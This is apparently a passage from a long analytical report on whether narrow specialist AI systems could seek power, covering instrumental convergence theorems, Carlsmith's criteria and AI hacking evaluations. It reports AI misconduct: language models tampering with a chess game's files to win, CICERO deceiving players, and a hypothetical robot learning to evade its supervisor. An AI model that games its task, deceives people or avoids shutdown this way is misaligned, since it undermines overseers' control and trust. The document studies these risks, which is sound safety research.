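The defences did help, and more search made KataGo harder to beat, though it did not remove the weakness. The adversary with the long, thin ring needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes an adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536.

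*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported better results for a mixed network design, which cut the ring attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is relatively easy. A harder test would use an adversary trained against the new defence.

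Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since changing the type of network did not help. A program that plays only against copies of itself never faces strategies it would not use. KataGo is superhuman against people playing normally, but not against someone who has rehearsed against a copy of it. This limits Aguirre's claim even for tasks with perfect scoring and unlimited practice. Such a weakness is serious for a specialist in a field with determined opponents, such as computer security, though it might help the people defending against that specialist.

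### The chief executive problem

Some tasks don't meet the conditions at all. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes two ways for an AI system to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task separately; AlphaZero is a clear case. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can understand new tasks with little or no training on them because it draws on what it learned elsewhere, as when a language model follows an unfamiliar instruction.

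Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that the task-based approach can't train an AI to be a chief executive, because nobody can generate the training data. A company takes years to succeed or fail, every company faces a different market, and a developer can't rerun a company's past with a different product. An AI system that did the job well would therefore have to learn most of its skills from other tasks, as human executives do.

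This argument seems right, and it implies that the recipe is less dangerous than Aguirre's sentence might suggest. Many jobs that give people power over others look similar to the chief executive's, so any AI systems that come to do them will probably be general models.

But a job consists of many tasks. A company can train one system to set prices, another to plan deliveries and a third to choose advertisements, and each of these tasks has a usable score. The company must still decide which of these things to do at all, and Ngo's argument fully applies to that decision. The two approaches also work well together. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned from a vast range of text, then trained it on scored problems, so the model didn't need to learn what a company is by trial and error.

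### Is the world like a chess game?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in late 2023 that chess has misled people about AI. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he wrote that chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power always make a program stronger. He argued that most work that matters depends on knowledge, much of it in the heads and private files of people in particular firms, and that getting more of it takes slow experiments. For example, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament, and generals discover the flaws in their plans when the battle starts.

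A reader replied under the essay that there is no sharp line between chess and the world, because the world also follows rules, namely the laws of physics. Chess is far too large to search completely, so programs rely on learned judgement, just as people do. The reader also mentioned AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans even though much of the map is hidden.

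The reader is right that complexity and hidden information are not decisive, and the Stratego result has since strengthened that point. The comparison with physics is much less convincing. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to simulate a war, because nobody knows the starting conditions, including what the other side's officers believe and how tired their soldiers are.

Lee also expected AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks once they had absorbed what people know. AlphaTensor, which had appeared a year earlier, is a counterexample. A system can produce knowledge that no person had when a computer can check its answers, but Lee's argument is much stronger when checking requires a factory or an army. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a superintelligent system might reduce the need for experiments by choosing designs that work even if some measurements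 are wrong. That would help more in engineering than in war, because materials, unlike enemies, don't change their behaviour to defeat a design.

### Building more things to practise on

A great deal of money is going into enlarging the set of trainable tasks. One method is to learn the simulator from recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then practised entirely inside that model. It then obtained diamonds in the real game, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. If this method improves, developers will need good recordings of a task instead of an easy way to attempt it repeatedly. Such recordings exist for driving and surgery as well as for games.

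Another method is to build practice environments by hand. In September 2025, TechCrunch described a rush of start-ups selling these environments to AI companies. Some of the environments imitate office software and let a program check whether an agent has finished its task. TechCrunch also cited a report that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on such environments within a year.

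Researchers have also turned parts of their own work into scored tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several from 2026, including training a small language model as fast as possible and using weaker models to train stronger ones. AI agents beat human experts at both. When work has no exact score, another language model can grade it against a list of criteria, as in MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of AI-written research papers.

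These methods are a good reason not to treat the table above as permanent. Ten years ago, the row for plasma control would have looked much worse. But a learned simulator is only reliable in situations similar to its recordings, and a system that practises in it for long enough may find strategies that work only because of the simulator's errors. Grading by a language model has a similar problem, because the system can learn to get high grades without doing the task well. Neither method helps much with war, where there are few recordings and the next opponent will also have learned from the last war.

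### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. They still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for computing hardware. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and stopped with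 more than half of the model credit unspent. When reviews pointed out weaknesses, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and one was repeated on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developers have since released stronger models. The other side can also point out that AI reviewers had already noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. If AI systems can recognise bad research, developers might be able to use their verdicts to train other systems, which would turn part of the open-ended task into a scored one.

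METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar pattern with newer evaluations. Its best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

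Performance inside AI companies also looks less impressive than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported from their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because everyday work and benchmark tasks differ in other ways besides how easy they are to check, but those other differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

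The evidence for a gap is convincing. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because the study of the two papers measured it at only one point in time. Open-ended skills may be improving too, but later. Repeating the study every few months with new papers and new models would do more than further argument to settle whether the gap is growing.

Narayanan suggested in a 2026 post that people can hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, while they keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. On this view, the recipe's reach grows as fast as people can write specifications. It would grow much faster if AI systems could write good ones themselves. METR has in effect tested whether they can by asking models to design new AI evaluations. This is much like designing a training environment, since both need a worthwhile task and a score that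 people can trust. METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

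## Would a specialist seek power outside its task?

No matter how many domains a training method works in, the specialists it produces could take over only if at least one of them sought power over people. In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would do so unless its designers took great care. He said it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting shutdown, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

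A chess robot can't play when it is switched off, so shutdown is a terrible outcome by its own standard. More hardware and energy would help it play better, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people to get them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about shutdown. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the same website, adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

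People have run chess programs for decades, and no chess engine has resisted being shut down. Lack of skill at the task can't explain this, because Stockfish is far better at chess than any human, and a user can still close it with one click.

Omohundro's argument is a good one about the robot he described, but he assumed two things about it that are not true of AlphaZero. First, he defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", and he was discussing systems powerful enough to predict what those actions would lead to, so the robot already knows that it is a machine with a plug. Second, the robot's goal covers all the chess it will ever play, whereas AlphaZero's training concerns only the result of the current game.

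AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, so every line it examines leads to another position or the end of the game, and none involves the machine being switched off. Training also couldn't have accidentally taught it to avoid shutdown, because a self-play game interrupted by a power cut has no result for the network to learn from.

### What a specialist can reach

The best argument for the safety of specialists starts with the chess engine. A system's *instrumental reach* is the range of means it can both represent and act on in pursuit of its goal. A chess engine's reach is limited to chess moves. It can't represent a bribe, and it couldn't offer one if it did. More computing power lets it search further ahead through those moves, but doesn't give it other ways to win.

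*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, makes the strongest version of the claim that a specialist would not seek power outside its task. It argues that people define the space a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space, so the program cannot "by definition" pursue its goal there. The post allows for one kind of exception. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

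"By definition" is slightly too strong, because a program can search whatever its software permits, which may differ from what its designers had in mind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects, but both learned to fight over them. The hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could use them. In one version, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, a trick OpenAI had not expected its simulator to allow.

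Specialists do seek something like power inside their domains. Agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to control resources such as blocks and ramps because this helped them win. Chess programs likewise protect their king, win material and keep their pieces mobile, all of which are useful in almost any plan, but they have no means of seeking advantage off the board.

### The power-seeking theorem

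Instrumental convergence, the general form of Omohundro's argument, is the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival and resources, the usual list includes keeping one's goals unchanged and becoming more capable. Critics suspected that people who believed this were imagining AI systems as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replied with a mathematical version of the argument that does not assume AI systems resemble humans.

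The paper studies Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, so the rewards the agent collects on the way to its final state hardly matter.

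Suppose that a patient agent has two options. It can go straight to state A and stay there for ever, or it can go to a junction and from there choose between B, C and D, where it will also stay for ever. Nobody has told us the rewards, so we draw one for each of the four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. A is best with probability 1/4, and going to the junction is best with probability 3/4. With nine states beyond the junction instead of three, the probability rises to 9/10. With $n$ states it is

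$$P(\text{junction is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If state A represents being switched off, the best policy avoids it for most ways of assigning the rewards, even though the calculation doesn't involve fear or ambition. Going to the junction is usually better because it leads to more of the states that might have the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require the rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, say 5, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In 6 of these the 5 goes to A, and in the other 18 it goes to a state beyond the junction. Their theorems generalise this kind of counting. Roughly, if the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set by some other route, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller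 one. This is what they mean when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

They also give power an exact definition, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards if the reward function is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

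The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues kept the rules of movement but considered arbitrary scoring rules in place of the usual one. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in a single state that never changes. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. So for most scoring rules, even ones that have nothing to do with eating dots, a patient player avoids the ghosts.

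Death in Pac-Man affects the calculation because it is one of the game's states. Unplugging the arcade machine corresponds to no state in the model, so there are no rewards to count for it, and the theorem implies nothing about whether an optimal player would avoid it. In the junction example, removing A from the model leaves B, C and D, and the agent no longer has any preference about A.

The same is true of AlphaZero. Its states are arrangements of pieces, and its final states are wins, losses and draws. The theorem could help explain why its play favours flexible positions. It gives no reason to expect AlphaZero to resist shutdown, because shutdown isn't a state in its domain. A developer could add an "off" state to the simulator that ends the game with no points whenever a simulated operator presses a button. A system trained on that game might well learn to keep the operator away from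 the button.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Even where shutdown is a state, the theorem is about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, whereas their model assumes it can. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also point out that designers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to specify good ones.

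*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement of optimality. Its result covers "retargetable" decision procedures, including those that make mistakes. A procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to many others. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that insofar as learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power under most settings of that reward, because an agent in the real world can bring about far more outcomes once it has power.

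That last reason shows why the extension doesn't apply to chess engines. AlphaZero is highly retargetable, since people can give it new rules and train it to win a different game. But power over people would not make any more chess positions available to it. The extension is more worrying for specialists whose possible outcomes include events in the outside world.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most thorough criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He considers a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's counting, most reward functions favour going there. In the earlier example, representing "off" by twelve states instead of one raises the probability that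 an "off" state is best from 25% to 80% (12/15).

Defenders can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe. Or they can answer that a sensible agent would treat all these versions of being off as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer but notes that defenders who give it abandon the method of counting. If twelve versions of being off should count as one, then it also matters how people counted the ways of being on.

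Counting rearrangements of rewards also reveals little about the rewards a particular system has. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street and is strongly averse to robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean only luck keeps him from being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of bad rearrangements without making any of them more likely. Similarly, training might reliably produce one of the rare reward functions that favour shutdown.

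These objections show that the 3/4 can't be read as a forecast. It is a probability over reward functions drawn at random, and training doesn't draw them at random. The theorem still shows that a system doesn't need a human-like instinct to avoid shutdown. It needs only a goal, a choice that affects whether it is shut down, and a reason to prefer some outcome that requires staying on.

Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The fear of takeover depends on the third. Money would help almost anyone, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad summarises work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may well tend to keep their options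 open. But Gallow doubts that this tendency leads to disempowering humans, which might itself reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also suggests, less convincingly, that capable systems will learn enough morality to hold back. The evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, declined to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a good answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of how a system would act. More importantly for specialists, AlphaZero has never learned anything about right and wrong, so no scruples would stop it if someone gave it the means to act beyond the board and a reason to use them. A chess engine is safe because it knows nothing about the world outside the game, and developers can change that without meaning to.

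### Carlsmith's three properties

Joe Carlsmith's report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out what a system would need before the argument about power applied to it. It would need three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
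- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would bring.

Carlsmith counts AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners because they compare possible futures and choose among them, which means that planning alone isn't the danger. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting shutdown or getting more computing power about as accurately as a person could, and would use that knowledge when it planned. AlphaGo and AlphaZero aren't strategically aware, because they model only the board games they play.

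The table below uses Carlsmith's judgements about planning and awareness for the first three systems. The other entries apply the same definitions.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No: board games bring little power | Yes | No: its model ends at the board |
| Self-driving car | No | Probably, in some cars | Probably not |
| GPT-3, a 2020 language model | No | Unclear | Only if it plans with what it knows |
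| Imagined hacking specialist, trained on real networks | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it learns about the networks' owners |

AlphaZero has one of the three properties, and another would be easy to add by training a similar system on a task that confers more power. In practice, most of the protection therefore comes from the system's lack of strategic awareness, which depends on what it has learned about the world.

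An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of damage. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town might die. But the system isn't trying to gain influence or prevent repairs, so the engineers can fix it once they notice the fault. A system that sought power would work against the engineers, and the damage would be much harder to contain.

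A system with all three properties won't necessarily seek power either. The grid system might understand power yet never consider plans to take it, perhaps because training had discouraged such plans. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to overlook a useful method every time it came up. AlphaZero doesn't have to do this, because no such method is available to it.

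### Bounded goals

A system might also have no use for power because its goal is too small. In the 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that, by the same thesis, the system's goal could be strictly limited in time and resources. Staying in existence and acquiring resources may have no value for such a goal.

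A translation system whose only goal is to produce the best translation of one page in five seconds on one computer would have no reason to survive into next week, because that would not improve the page. Stealing a data centre would take longer than five seconds, and the goal doesn't allow for a second computer. AlphaZero's goal is nearly as limited. Even if it understood shutdown, being shut down between games would not interfere with its goal, whereas shutting down Omohundro's robot would prevent all its future chess games.

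Bounded goals are a good reason to expect less power-seeking, but AI systems' goals may not stay bounded. People want long tasks done, such as running factories and winning elections, and Carlsmith expects competition to push developers towards systems that handle these tasks from start to finish. Developers also can't write a goal directly into a trained network. They select networks that score well, and a network trained on long sequences of steps may come to value things far in the future. A time limit also becomes less protective as a system gets faster, because the system can do more before time runs out.

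Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in a 2021 paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the standard argument that AI could cause a catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI systems will outgrow human control assumes general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them. But "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end, in the claim that a superintelligent system could keep a foolish goal forever. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument fails because no single sense makes both steps true.

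AlphaZero is a very pure example of instrumental intelligence. It can't evaluate whether winning at chess is worthwhile, and it can't look for ways to win other than playing. But a system could have the first limitation without the second. It could use extensive knowledge of people, money and computers to serve a fixed goal without ever evaluating that goal. Müller and Cannon's distinction explains why a chess engine doesn't act outside chess, but it doesn't rule out this dangerous combination of wide instrumental reach and no human-like reflection.

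### What Bengio and colleagues conclude

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are much less worried about specialists than about general agents. They judge that systems that can detect cancer in medical images, or that are already superhuman at predicting protein structures or playing chess, are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

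The judgement rests on an account that divides agency into goals, intelligence (including knowledge) and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way, so removing any one prevents most of the risk. A chess program has the goal of winning, but its knowledge and affordances are limited to the game. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but can barely act on the world.

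This argument is based on how such systems work, since nobody has measured how much knowledge an escape would take, but it fits the record of chess engines. Based on this argument, Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing a specialist's domain so that it leaves out skills that would help it escape, such as persuasion and hacking. They would also limit its actions to the task, such as driving a car or running the robots in a drug laboratory. They note that specialists could still cause trouble by colluding with specialists that have complementary skills, or by finding a way to create more capable versions of themselves.

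Limiting a system's actions is harder if the system communicates with people. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI system on an isolated computer can affect the world through its operators, who read what it writes and may act on it. A chess engine also communicates with people, but only by suggesting moves.

### Deception inside a game

The board game Diplomacy tests this boundary better than chess. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta announced CICERO, a program that combined a language model with a planning system and played Diplomacy online against people. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

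Meta trained CICERO to be largely honest with the people it spoke to. *AI deception* (2024), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, examined its games and found that it deceived people anyway. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It arranged for Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to support England if anyone invaded there.

This is a clear case of a specialist misleading people to achieve its goal, but the deception stayed within the game. Messages to other players are moves in Diplomacy, and breaking a promise is often a strong move. CICERO's plans covered armies, fleets and the intentions of six other players, so it could lie to England to improve its position. It could not plan to lie to Meta's engineers to get more computing power, because its planner had no way to represent the engineers or put a value on their help.

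In another incident from the same survey, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model had learned from human messages and produced the sort of excuse a human might give. CICERO had not tried to prevent the outage, and nothing suggests that the lie served any purpose in its planning. But its language model could produce sentences about life outside the game, which no chess engine can do. If a system used such knowledge to plan, instead of merely repeating it, ignorance of the outside world would no longer keep it safe.

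### Tampering with a chess game

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported an experiment that comes close to Omohundro's scenario. It asked language models to beat a much stronger chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. When they were losing, some of the models tampered with the game, though nobody had told them to cheat.

The chess engine was by far the better player, but it had no representation of computer files, so changing the record of the game was not among the options it could compare. The language models playing against it had learned about computers from their training text and had a way to act on that knowledge. Both sides had the goal of winning, but only the language models could pursue it by acting outside the game.

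The tampering required both broad knowledge and access to the computer. Without access, a language model could only have described the trick. The engine, if connected to the same files, would have gone on playing chess, because its search compares only chess moves. The tampering is good evidence that Omohundro was right about what a simple goal can lead to in a system with broad knowledge. It isn't evidence that the models wanted to survive or to have power over anyone, because tampering was a quicker way to finish the task.

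The experiment also provides evidence about general models, not specialists. It is mildly reassuring about specialists, because the weaker chess players behaved worst. Skill at the task did not go together with the ability to find a way around it.

### Where the boundary lies

These cases suggest that the label "narrow" is a poor guide to safety. AlphaZero is safe in this respect because it trained entirely in a simulator that contained only a board. An equally specialised system could learn from a world that contains people, computers and its own off switch.

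Imagine a robot that moves packages in a real warehouse. Its developers train it on the job and score it by the number of packages it moves per shift. The direct route takes it past a supervisor, who stops it for the rest of the shift when it comes too close to people. On the direct route it moves 100 packages in a full shift, but on 40% of shifts the supervisor stops it halfway and it moves only 50. Its average is

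$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 50 = 80$$

A longer route that avoids the supervisor gives 90 packages every time. Training will therefore favour the longer route, and the robot will have learned to avoid shutdown. If it happens to discover that stacking boxes in front of the supervisor's window lets it use the direct route unseen, it will lose the time needed to deliver two packages but still score 98, so training will favour that even more strongly.

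The robot can learn to avoid being stopped if three conditions hold: stopping lowers its score, something in its inputs predicts when it will be stopped, and its actions can change that. It doesn't need to fear death or know what a supervisor is. AlphaZero's training meets none of the three conditions.

A learned model like MuZero's makes the problem more likely, because it keeps whatever information helps to predict rewards. In Go this is information about the stones, but in the warehouse it would include the supervisor, whose behaviour affects the score. The robot could therefore learn about its operators without anyone deciding to teach it. Carlsmith similarly writes that more sophisticated systems may infer strategically important facts from data where no human would have expected to find them.

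Developers can remove some of this incentive. For example, if they leave interrupted shifts out of the training data, the robot will no longer lose points when someone stops it. They can also train it in a simulator without people, but it may then be dangerous around real ones. In a warehouse, that danger is a more immediate concern than the robot resisting human control. Many useful specialists will have to learn about people just to avoid hitting them.

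Still, blocking one supervisor's window is very far from takeover. The robot's data contain nothing about governments, banks or the company that built it. It would be avoiding one kind of interruption in one building, and might fail to do so if somebody moved the boxes. To develop strategic awareness, it would have to learn how the wider world works from a record of moving packages, which seems very unlikely however long it trained.

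A specialist is much closer to seeking power outside its task when that task is about people or computers. A system trained to persuade real customers has to model what people believe and how to change it. A system trained to break into real networks has to learn how people detect intruders and shut them out. If it runs on such a network, that knowledge is also relevant to how people could shut it down.

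## Could one specialist cause a catastrophe?

A specialist that never seeks power could still cause serious harm if its field is dangerous enough. Carlsmith gives four examples of narrow systems that could do great harm. One skilled at hacking could copy itself onto many computers, one skilled in science could design a new virus, one that controls automated weapons could use them, and one skilled at manipulating people could change the result of an election.

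All four examples assume a system that already makes plans and understands what power would bring it. Carlsmith thinks narrowness helps even then, but he uses the examples to warn that it might not help enough. A system that can do one kind of scientific research, but can't hack, invest, persuade people or plan a war, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. A specialist like AlphaZero would be skilled but wouldn't understand what power would bring it, so whatever else a catastrophe required would have to come from somewhere else, most likely from people.

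A catastrophe also doesn't have to be a takeover. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people without putting any AI system in charge.

### Fields that lead to power

In a written exchange in 2021, Ngo predicted that AI systems would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while being far less general than people had expected those tasks to require. Yudkowsky replied that he was fine with the idea of an AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis "before the world ends". The hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He was much less comfortable with the idea of an AI system designing tiny machines for protein-based factories to build. He called these "different orders of problem" and thought it was no coincidence that only the tiny machines offered a path to "pivotal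 impact", meaning roughly enough influence to change the course of the world.

A proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This result is consistent with both Yudkowsky's remark and Ngo's prediction, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. But it does show that a solution can be extremely hard to find and still bring very little power, since mathematicians had failed to settle the hypothesis for more than 160 years and the proof gave nobody military power.

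Yudkowsky's remark also suggests that the fields which bring decisive power require a deeper kind of intelligence. If so, specialists would master the harmless fields first, and only general agents would reach the dangerous ones. Differences in testing explain part of this pattern more simply, since a computer can check a proof, but someone has to build a tiny machine to find out whether it works. Hacking doesn't fit Yudkowsky's view well, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded, and a successful attack brings real power. Mathematical ability can be dangerous too. A program that could only factor very large numbers would have no knowledge of the world, but its owner could use it to read many other people's encrypted messages.

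### Hacking

As a training task, hacking is more like chess than like running a company. A developer can simulate a network, let a program attack it, check whether the program got in, and restore the network for the next attempt.

The best evidence of what AI can do in this field comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

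GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulated attack, on a small and weakly defended network. That attack had 32 steps and would have taken a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

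Twelve runs are enough to show that the success was not luck. If the model's true success rate on this network were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be

$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$$

so the true rate is probably higher than that. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of each of these groups.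 Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite".

Neither test involved a specialist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the strongest hacking models as general-purpose models trained for a wide range of tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. In the Zero Energy test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A program trained only on simulated networks might struggle to improvise like that. So although the results are good evidence that AI could master the field, they are weak evidence that a specialist could do so alone.

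A specialist that reached this level would still need a target and a reason to attack it. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability partly as carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". Even at that level, a person can supply the goal. The specialist would also have to turn access into something useful, such as money or a political concession, and keep that access once the network's owners began unplugging machines.

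Self-replication would be a further skill beyond hacking, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures a simplified form of it separately. A specialist might have an advantage at copying itself because it can run on much less hardware than a leading general model, perhaps even on a stolen laptop that couldn't run the general model. A small hacking specialist that copied itself would behave much like a computer worm, and could do enormous damage without having any plan for what to do afterward.

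Criminals have had little need for the most advanced skills so far. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic attackers can still get in through flaws that are years old, and he sees no rise yet in attacks that use previously unknown ones. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that it already can, and describes recent intrusions in which AI did most of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming its readers. But the two accounts are compatible, because spies attack targets that ordinary criminals would leave alone.

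### Biological design

The evidence from biology concerns specialists much more directly. RFdiffusion, for example, only designs new proteins to meet a stated requirement. Genome language models learn from DNA sequences roughly as ordinary language models learn from text. *PhageBench* (2026), which tests how well language models understand the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, cites a 2025 study by King and colleagues on using genome language models to design new viruses of this kind. These viruses don't infect people, and doctors would like to use them against antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

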